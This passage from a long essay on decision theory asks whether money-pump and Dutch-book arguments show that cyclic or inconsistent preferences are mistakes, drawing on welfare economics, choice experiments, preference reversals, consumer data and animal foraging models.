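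The rule can't rank options in a circle, even though her preferences do. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. Then she could never choose B when A was available, C when B was available, or A when C was available. Offered all three, she could choose none of them, but she has to choose something. Bernheim and Rangel observe that nobody could turn a planner who followed their rule into a money pump. The argument depends on including her choices from sets of more than two options. If we knew only her choices between pairs, the rule would reproduce her circle.

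The rule sometimes agrees with the unanimity standard. Suppose an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a phone number, affects how much someone will pay for things, but her choices are consistent for any given number. She then has a different value assignment for each number. If she could face any set of options after seeing any of the numbers, the rule ranks x above y exactly when all these assignments do. We can't divide the professor into consistent selves this way, because her circle doesn't come from changing circumstances.

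Bernheim and Rangel designed the rule so that it never overrules a choice. If someone picks strawberry jam over any one other flavour but takes nothing when offered thirty flavours, the rule counts both taking the strawberry jam and taking nothing as good choices from the thirty. This sensibly avoids imposing a view on her, but it causes trouble in the case of the professor and the dean.

Bernheim and Rangel treat a series of decisions as one choice among all the outcomes it could lead to. In the Upfront Money Pump, those outcomes include A, and the professor ends up with A⁻. If we count this as one of her choices, she has chosen A⁻ when A was available, so the rule no longer ranks A above A⁻, even though she has paid and got nothing in return.

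They do let us ignore choices that are a poor guide to someone's welfare, for example because she was confused or manipulated. The professor isn't confused, since she knows every offer in advance. Perhaps the dean is manipulating her, but if we think so only because he gets her to pay for nothing, we have already decided that the payment is a loss. Alternatively, we could say that A was never really available, because she would have swapped it later. The rule would then still rank A above A⁻, but she would not have passed up A.

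The rule also doesn't help the professor who loses track of the fee. If she loses track of it every time, she always chooses A⁻ over A, and the rule ranks A⁻ higher. Bernheim and Rangel would see no hidden mistake here, because they take choices as a guide to welfare without asking why people make them. To say that she is mistaken, we need evidence of what she cares about, such as whether she would admit the mistake.

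### When people see which rule they broke

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people regard their inconsistent choices as errors. Their main results come from 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. For each of a series of rules, participants first decided whether to have it applied automatically to their choices between lotteries or to choose for themselves. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who picked one lottery over a second, and the second over a third, would automatically get the first over the third. The rules appeared as patterns of coloured circles, without any details of the lotteries.

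The participants then made 33 choices between actual lotteries that earlier research suggested would lead many of them to break the rules. Finally, they saw each rule they had endorsed next to their choices that broke it. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Any of their decisions, original or revised, could determine what they earned.

To check whether people would endorse any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule, such as one that picks the third lottery over the first in the example above. About 85% of people endorsed the standard rules, while only about 10% endorsed the opposites. Even so, people who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't. The table shows what people did when they saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed.

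| Rule they had endorsed | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% |

In the remaining cases, people changed some choices but still broke the rule, or changed their choices and also gave up the rule.

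The professor's preferences break the rule of transitivity. When participants' choices conflicted with this rule, they changed the choices to fit it in two-thirds of cases and hardly ever gave up the rule. This suggests that many people with circular choices would be willing to revise them. But the numbers are small, and nobody in the experiment lost money through circular choices. Participants learned only that they had broken a rule they had endorsed.

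The rule closest to the comparison between A and A⁻ is stochastic dominance, which tells people to take one lottery over another if it gives at least as good a chance of winning more than any given amount. This was the most popular rule, endorsed by 90% of participants, but people left nearly half of the conflicts between it and their choices unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that people revised least under the three rules that involve combining probabilities, and may not have understood why their choices broke them. It is much easier to see that a contract with a fee is worse than the same contract without one, so the unresolved conflicts may not show that people fail to recognise a plain loss.

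Some people may also have been tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at the last, although that difference could be due to chance. In a version where choosing for oneself instead of using the rule cost $1, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

Nielsen and Rehbeck then ran a shorter online study with 500 people, which tested only the independence rule, the condition on mixed gambles that Lederman would give up. People changed their choices to fit this rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite also in 31%. So at least for this rule, which is one of the harder ones, the online revisions are poor evidence that people had recognised a mistake.

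Participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices as to give up the independence rule. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. Perhaps people who reflected less were more willing to defer to the rule, but Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that such correlations are hard to interpret. One participant switched every choice that broke the rule to what the rule would pick, and wrote that those choices had been the most troubling to make. This person may have used the rule to settle choices that had been undecided all along.

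### Losing points over two bets

Research on preference reversals comes closer to the professor's situation. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein report three experiments in which people chose between pairs of bets and later bid for each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning, and the other a larger prize. People who chose the bet with the better chance often bid more for the other one.

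Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein* is a May 1968 recording of a conversation with a student who had done this. Lichtenstein and Slovic published the transcript, which lists his bids.

| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,600 points (11 chances in 36) | 150 points (25 in 36) | 500, 650, 550 |
| Safe bet | 400 points (35 chances in 36) | 100 points (1 in 36) | 400, 400, 400 |

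The bets are worth almost the same on average, about 385 points each. The student chose the safe bet all three times but always bid more for the long shot. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and his choices, he said he was.

Gray explains in *Preference Reversal*, a set of course slides, how to pump money from someone like the student. Suppose a trader sells him the long shot for 550 points, his last bid. The trader then lets him swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buys the safe bet back for 400. The student again has no bet, but he has 150 points fewer than when he started. He is satisfied with each bid and each choice, but like the diner who approved of every change of topping, he might still mind the overall result.

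The pump works only if he would both buy and sell at the prices he gave. That may not be a safe assumption, because people often ask more for something they own than they would pay for it, as the students with the mugs did. If 550 points was the least he would accept for the long shot, he might refuse to pay that much for it, and then the trader could not start the pump.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, tested what happens when people actually lose money through such trades, and found that the reversals subsided. People may simply have learned which bids the experimenter would punish, so the result doesn't show that the losses made them see their mistake. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, caution against reading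 much into experiments that use money pumps to impose losses for reversals.

Reversals can also fade in other ways. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people bid in an auction where the next-best bid sets the price. Reversals appeared in the first round, but by the fifth, people's bids were generally consistent with their choices. Bids and choices did not become consistent in this way when people priced the bets individually. Reversals can even disappear if people watch a series of lotteries played out before they make any decisions. So some of the improvement after a loss may come from experience with the bets or the procedure rather than from the loss.

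### Old standards and new ones

Someone who changes her choices after seeing a conflict between them in an experiment may have had a standard all along and failed to apply it. She may instead have formed a new standard during the experiment, or she may be doing what she thinks the experimenter wants. Only the first explanation would show that her original choices were already worse by her own lights.

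Deference to the experimenter doesn't explain all of the results. In the laboratory, people gave up the opposite rules far more readily than the standard ones, although Nielsen and Rehbeck presented the conflicts in the same neutral way. They also mention a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky explained to people how they had broken a principle, and few revised their choices. Deference still plausibly explains some of the online revisions, since online participants changed their choices to fit a rule as often as to fit its opposite.

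The possibility that people form new standards is harder to rule out. Nielsen and Rehbeck trust the later choices because people make them with more information about the rules and what they imply. But information can change what someone wants as well as reveal it. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) argues that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. He wonders in what sense the preferences exist if different ways of asking produce different orderings.

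The same could be true of the rules. Probably few of the undergraduates had thought about transitivity before they saw it presented with coloured circles. They endorsed it before they saw the conflict, which is some evidence of an independent standard, but the session lasted only about an hour. If the standard was new, Williamson's argument about future selves implies that it can't show that their earlier choices were mistakes by the lights they had at the time.

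The professor's loss depends on whether she wanted the money, not on whether she ever endorsed transitivity. Experimenters take such wants for granted. Nielsen and Rehbeck, for example, assume that people will choose a larger certain sum over a smaller one. This is a reasonable assumption about nearly everyone, and if it is true, people had this preference before they entered the laboratory. To test directly whether a loss counts by someone's own lights, we could adapt the choice offered to the ticket holder and ask a participant, before any trading, whether she would rather have a bet with a fee or the same bet without it. If she chooses to avoid the fee and still minds it after trading, the questioning at the end is unlikely to have created the standard by which she counts it as a loss.

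### When attitudes to features conflict too

Attitudes to features can also conflict, and a person may never have settled how much each feature matters. Thoma gives the example of someone choosing between three equally priced flats, which we can call the park flat, the station flat and the suburban flat. The numbers in the table are just ranks, with 3 for the best flat in each respect.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Closeness to nature |
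|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Station | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Suburban | 3 | 1 | 2 |

To compare two flats, the renter counts the respects in which each is better. She therefore prefers the station flat to the park flat, the suburban flat to the station flat, and the park flat to the suburban flat. If she added up the ranks instead, all three flats would tie at 6. Doubling the weight of size would put the suburban flat first, doubling the weight of the commute would put the station flat first, and doubling the weight of closeness to nature would put the park flat first. Her attitudes don't determine which weights she should use.

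Thoma thinks it may be indeterminate which flat is best for such a person. If so, the person can't choose the wrong one by her own lights. She could even change her mind every day without acting against her interests, as long as changing cost her nothing.

But suppose an estate agent charges her €20 for each change. She starts with the park flat, moves round the circle and ends up back in the park flat with €60 less. Her flat is the same size, the same distance from work and just as close to nature as before. She is therefore worse off however she weighs these features against money, provided that money counts for something.

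This resembles the unanimity standard, but here the verdict doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of inner voters, as the verdict on the professor did. The renter's possible weights only have to cover the features she cares about, not fit her preferences among the flats. We can find out which features those are separately, for example from what she asks the estate agent. The same reasoning applies to the professor's A⁻.

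This measure identifies few losses. If the renter starts with the park flat and ends with the station flat and €20 less, we can't say she has lost anything, because the extra space and shorter commute might be worth €20 to her.

Attitudes to a single feature can also be vague. In another of Thoma's examples, someone wants a tasteful flat, but a small enough change, such as a single ornate door handle, never seems to make the difference between tasteful and tacky. She lets a friend replace her fixtures one at a time and is indifferent to each replacement, yet she ends up with a flat she finds clearly tacky and no better in any other way. Her desire for a tasteful flat is definite enough to show that she has lost something, even if she can't say which replacement made the flat tacky.

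Thoma leaves aside a harder case, in which someone's desires are definite and only circular preferences can represent them. The professor may be like this, sure that one step in rank matters more than $500 and equally sure that $1,000 matters more than two steps. Her preferences among the contracts would then accurately summarize what she cares about, and an economist could make them consistent only by declaring her desires irrational. The $20 would still be a loss, because neither attitude gives her any reason to pay it for nothing.

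The verdict is less secure if her attitude to money is divided. Suppose she wants more money because it would give her time to write, and less because she thinks wealth has made her colleagues dull, and she has no settled view of how these reasons compare. If the $20 would pay for an hour of childcare but is far too little to make anyone dull, giving it up is still a loss. But if even small sums matter to her in both ways, A⁻ is worse than A in one respect and better in another, and her attitudes to features don't show that it is worse for her overall.

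## If not the agent's own lights, what else could make the loss count?

Suppose the professor's attitude to money is so divided that nothing in it shows A⁻ to be worse for her than A. An advocate of the money-pump argument could then look for a reason to care about the $60 that doesn't depend on her own lights. One option is to measure the loss by an outside standard, such as money. The other is to treat the payment as a symptom of something already wrong with her preferences, even if the loss doesn't matter in itself.

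### Six dollars out of eighteen

Economists have developed an outside standard for judging shoppers' choices. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) proposed the money pump index, the share of a shopper's spending that someone could extract by exploiting conflicts between her purchases. Suppose a shopper buys only bread and cheese, and their prices change from one week to the next.

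| Week | Bread | Cheese | What she buys | What she pays | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 loaves, 1 cheese | $9 | $6 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 1 loaf, 4 cheeses | $9 | $6 |

In each week, she could have bought the other week's basket and had $3 left over. Economists usually infer that she preferred the basket she chose, so her two purchases reveal opposite preferences. If the prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket in the week it was cheap, sell it to her in the week it was expensive, and make $3 each time. She spent $18 in total, but would have spent $12 on the same food if she had swapped the two purchases. The index is therefore 6/18, or one third.

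A conflict can also involve more than two purchases. The index then compares what the shopper paid with what she would have paid for the second basket at the first prices, the third basket at the second prices, and so on, ending with the first basket at the last prices.

Echenique and colleagues applied this to the checkout records of 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped the food purchases into 26 four-week periods. In 395 households, at least one pair of periods conflicted in the way the shopper's two weeks do. Searching for circles of three or four periods added only one more household. But most of the conflicts were small, with an index typically about 6%, or $12.80 of the $213 that the average household spent in a month.

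Even these small conflicts may not be real. The records gave the shelf price of each item but included coupons only when somebody used them, so the true prices were uncertain. Echenique and colleagues found that price errors as large as the usual spread of coupon discounts, about 1.1 cents per unit, could explain every conflict. They acknowledge that their test tends to miss real conflicts, but they had to cut the assumed errors to a fifth of that size before even 5% of the conflicts looked too large to come from price errors.

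The index was higher for older, poorer and less educated households. These households might, for example, have used more coupons, so we can't conclude from this that their values were less consistent.

A low index is not good evidence of consistent values either. Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their budgets among the foods at random, and on average only three or four of the 494 had any conflicts, far fewer than among the real households.

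It is also unclear how to add up the losses, even in dollars. Afriat's efficiency index, an older measure, is based on the share of every budget we would have to write off as waste to remove the conflict. That only requires breaking a cycle at its weakest link, whereas the money pump index adds up the losses at every link. Echenique and colleagues construct a case in which Afriat's index shows almost no inconsistency but their money pump index approaches 100% of spending.

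### The same receipts from different shoppers

Echenique and colleagues call the trader who would profit from the shopper's choices "a fictional character". Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, describe the waste without him. The shopper could have saved the $6 by buying her two baskets in the opposite order. For longer records, they look for the cheapest way to match the baskets a shopper bought with the prices she faced. They draw on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving things from one set of places to another at the lowest cost.

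They prove that if the shopper has stable values of a certain kind, the most a trader could extract from her equals the least she can have wasted. Suppose a given basket is worth the same to her in either week, and she wants as much total value as she can get for her money. Then, however she values bread and cheese, she could have had the same total value for at least $6 less.

This resembles the unanimity standard, because every value assignment of this kind counts the $6 as waste. But the theorem doesn't show that she has any such values, and shoppers with quite different attitudes could have ended up with the same receipts.

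A shopper might always go by last week's prices. If the prices alternate, she buys four loaves in the week when she wrongly thinks bread is cheap. Her values are consistent, and the $6 is a loss by her own lights. Lanier and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, one can work out from enough receipts how much a shopper values different baskets, if the prices she believes she faces follow the same overall distribution as the real ones.

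Another shopper might have had guests who love bread in the first week and guests who love cheese in the second. She would have refused the cheaper order, because it would have given her cheese in the first week and bread in the second. A third shopper might have no settled view about bread and cheese, and fill her basket from whichever display is nearer the door. The index is one third for all three shoppers, even though their reasons differ.

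Echenique and colleagues looked for changing tastes in ice cream purchases, which rise in summer. The index averaged 1.52% between summer and winter, lower than the 2.16% between winter and spring, so they found no sign that seasonal tastes were causing the conflicts. They add that stores may lower prices when demand is highest, which could hide a change in taste.

Sometimes a trader could make money even from a shopper whose purchases don't conflict. In an example from Lanier and colleagues, someone buys one unit of each of two goods when each costs $1 per unit, and later buys two units of each when the price is $2 per unit. She spends $10 in total, but buying the two baskets in the opposite order would have cost $8. Yet a single value assignment fits both purchases, since she spent only $2 the first time and the larger basket would have cost $4. She may want more of these goods during a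 holiday. To exclude such cases, we can count only schemes in which the trader never loses money on an exchange. This scheme wouldn't count because he would have to lose $2 before making $4.

Lanier and colleagues also criticise averaging the index over all of a household's conflicts. They describe a shopper with four conflicts, from which a trader could extract an average of $1.50 each. A slight change to one purchase removes two of the conflicts, but the average rises to $2. They would instead count what the trader could make with his best strategy, which is $2 in both cases.

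With a measure like this, an advocate can calculate fairly precisely how much a shopper overspent. But the advocate is no longer criticising the shopper or the hermit on their own terms. The shopper with the guests could accept the calculation and see no reason to shop differently, just as the hermit could agree that he is $60 down.

### Eating more by choosing in a circle

An outside standard may not favour consistency. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that an animal's best strategy for reproductive success can produce intransitive choices. This is because the options it doesn't take still affect what it can expect in future, and one of them may serve as insurance against a run of bad luck.

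McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, found that an animal which maximises its rate of food intake can choose intransitively. In their model, prey can disappear or reappear, and some prey take longer to handle than others. A simplified case with invented numbers shows how the animal's choices can form a circle. Suppose an animal comes across two prey at once, can eat only one at a time, and wants as much food as possible.

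| Prey | Units of food | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 3 |

If it finds A and B, it should eat A first, because B will still be there four minutes later, whereas A would be gone if it ate B first. If it finds B and C, it should eat B first, because it can then eat C as well. But if it finds A and C, it can eat only one of them, and C has more food. The animal therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. An animal that avoided this cycle by choosing A over C would eat one unit less whenever it found those two.

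The University of Bristol paper *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* applies the idea to a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. Because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate, house B may be a better purchase than house A when only those two are for sale, but a worse one when house C is for sale too.

We could remove the circle in the animal's preferences by describing its options more finely, as we did with Maurice's. It is really choosing between whole meals, and it always prefers the larger one. But an observer who recorded only its first choice each time would find that it violated transitivity, even though weighing its food would reveal no mistake. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* distinguishes economic from biological rationality for this sort of reason, and mentions apparent violations of economic rationality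 in starlings, hummingbirds, amoebas and honeybees. An advocate who appeals to an outside standard therefore has to specify the standard and check whether consistent agents do better by it.

### Surviving among exploiters

Some people use an outside standard without meaning to criticise the agent. In the online exchange about money pumps, the writer who imagined an agent walking forever between apples, bananas and carrots found money pumps compelling as arguments about engineering, security and survival. On this view, they show what preferences must be like to remain stable when others are trying to exploit them. The writer did not think that they show which preferences are permissible.

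This claim is about cause and effect, so it doesn't depend on whether the agent minds the loss. An animal that gave away all its food would starve even if it wanted to give the food away. The writer also suggested that an agent that is happy to lose time, energy and materials might be less of a threat to other agents, because it competes with them less for those resources.

The claim seems right about some environments. A professor surrounded by deans would soon run short of money, but an animal whose prey come and go may do better with intransitive choices. It is less clear how hostile ordinary markets are. Echenique and colleagues mention a debate among economists about whether exploiters would drive inconsistent consumers out of the market, but take no side.

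The other writer in the exchange agreed that a hostile environment could explain why humans are partly coherent, but doubted that advanced AI systems would face the same pressure. The writer also thought it would beg the question to assume that an AI system would change its preferences because it expected others to exploit it. That assumption does seem to presuppose that the system already wants to avoid such losses.

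So the survival argument can explain why we might expect agents like the professor to be rare. But it doesn't show that she has made a mistake, just as the extinction of a peaceful tribe wouldn't show that its members were wrong to value peace.

### The loss as a symptom

The second alternative begins with beliefs. Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay *Truth and Probability* gave an early version of the Dutch book argument. His first complaint about people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability was that their choices would depend on how someone presented the options, which he thought absurd. He then added, briefly, that a cunning bettor could make them lose whatever happened.

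David Lewis made a similar point in a passage that Levy quotes. Lewis observed that "sneaky Dutchmen" are rare, and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to do business with him. He thought the real problem was that someone vulnerable to a Dutch book has contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, and that this is irrational whether or not it is risky.

The agent who buys the bookmaker's two rain tickets, for example, values the pair at $1.20. But the pair is the same as a guaranteed dollar, so she has put two values on one thing, and the 20 cents she loses is the difference between them.

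Several philosophers have developed this reading. Brian Skyrms uses the cunning bettor to dramatise the inconsistency in how the agent values her options. Brad Armendt says the agent has a divided mind, because she gives the same option two values. David Christensen doesn't require her to be willing to bet. He holds that degrees of belief sanction some betting prices as fair, and that there is something wrong with beliefs that sanction as fair a set of bets that is sure to lose.

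This reading still assumes that the agent values the pair of tickets at the sum of their separate values. The man who needs his bus fare doesn't value pairs this way, so he need not have two opinions about the pair. A simpler case doesn't need this assumption. Suppose somebody would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, but only 50 cents for one that pays $1 unless it stays dry. The two tickets pay out in the same circumstances, so she values one bet in two ways.

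### Does the professor value anything twice?

The student Lichtenstein interviewed fairly clearly had two opinions about the same thing. His bids put the long shot above the safe bet and his choices put it below, and both seem to answer the same question. Two such opinions are harder to find in cyclic preferences, because the professor gives only one answer to each of three questions: whether she prefers A or B, B or C, and C or A.

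An advocate could try to derive a second answer by arguing that the professor, who prefers A to B and B to C, is committed to preferring A to C, although she actually prefers C to A. But this inference assumes that preferences must be transitive, which the advocate is trying to show. The simpler pair of rain tickets doesn't raise this problem, because logic alone shows that they pay out in the same circumstances.

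An example of Levy's also relies on transitivity. Translated into contracts, it treats C when the alternative is A and C when the alternative is B as separate options. The professor prefers the first to A, A to B, and B to the second. If she has to treat the two as the same contract, she seems to rank it both first and last. But she has never compared B with C when the alternative is A. We can rank that version of C above B only by inferring it from her preferences for that version over A and for A over B.

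Perhaps the dean values the whole series of swaps twice. She approves of each of the three swaps but would reject them taken together, because they amount to paying $60 for nothing. Yet when she approves of the last swap, she is comparing A⁻ with B, not with the contract she began with, so approving of each swap isn't the same as approving of the series.

Even Dougherty's scheme, in which the agent prefers to make each swap whether or not she makes the others, doesn't quite supply the missing opinion. She prefers three swaps to two, two to one, and one to none, but none to all three, which is just another cycle. To get two opinions about one package, we would need the principle that someone who approves of every part of a package in this way must also approve of the whole, and a defender of cyclic preferences would reject it.

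### Three orders and three contracts

Ramsey's complaint about presentation applies more easily to the professor. Suppose the dean lets her choose between two of the contracts, and then between her pick and the third. He charges nothing, and she can end up with any of the three whichever pair he starts with.

| First choice | Second choice | Result if she takes each choice as it comes | Result if she looks ahead |
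|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Her pick or C | C | B |
| B or C | Her pick or A | A | C |
| C or A | Her pick or B | B | A |

In the first row, for example, she picks A over B and then C over A. If she looks ahead, she sees that picking A would leave her with C and picking B would leave her with B. She prefers B to C, so she picks B. Whether or not she looks ahead, the dean can give her whichever contract he likes by choosing the order. If her preferences were consistent and without ties, she would get her favourite contract every time.

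This shows something odd about her preferences without involving any payment. Someone who liked the three contracts equally might also end up with a different contract depending on the order, but wouldn't mind which order the dean used. The professor does mind, because she prefers an order that gives her C to one that gives her A, one that gives her A to one that gives her B, and one that gives her B to one that gives her C. Her preferences among the orders are therefore circular too, and she couldn't tell the dean which order would suit her best.

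A defender of her preferences might accept all this and deny that it is a fault, since nothing is wrong with any of the three contracts on the covering measure. For Ramsey's word "absurd" to apply, we need a reason to think her choice ought not to depend on the order, and it is not clear that the choices themselves can provide one.

### The last apple

Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we can't call choices inconsistent without referring to something outside them. Suppose a dinner guest takes nothing when there is one apple in the fruit basket, but would take an apple if there were two. He fails the usual tests of consistency, because he could take an apple or nothing in both cases and his choice between them changes. But his choices make sense once we know that he doesn't want to take the last apple.

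Sen's more general point is that choices, unlike statements, can't contradict each other on their own. "It is raining" contradicts "it is not raining", but taking an apple on one occasion and leaving one on another conflict only given some account of what the guest is trying to do, including any manners he wants to observe. Similarly, the hungry animal's choices among A, B and C look inconsistent until we learn that it is trying to get the largest meal and that the prey won't remain available.

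This argument doesn't undermine Lewis's criticism, because that criticism concerns opinions, which can contradict each other. The professor's circle consists of preferences, and whether those can contradict each other depends on what a preference is. If preferring C to A means judging that C is better for her, then her three judgements can't all be true, provided that when one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Most philosophers accept this condition, though Larry Temkin has argued against it. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, or to rank one option higher when comparing the two, as Gustafsson suggests, they aren't true or false and can't contradict each other in this way.

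If the advocate does show that the three judgements conflict, the professor is equally at fault whether or not the dean makes her an offer. The $60 loss is then unnecessary to the argument, except perhaps as evidence, and it is not very reliable evidence. The shopper who goes by last week's prices loses money although her values are consistent, and a professor who sticks to a plan can keep both her money and her cyclic preferences. The money pump was meant to show that cyclic preferences are a fault, but an advocate who treats the loss as a symptom of that fault needs an independent argument for it.
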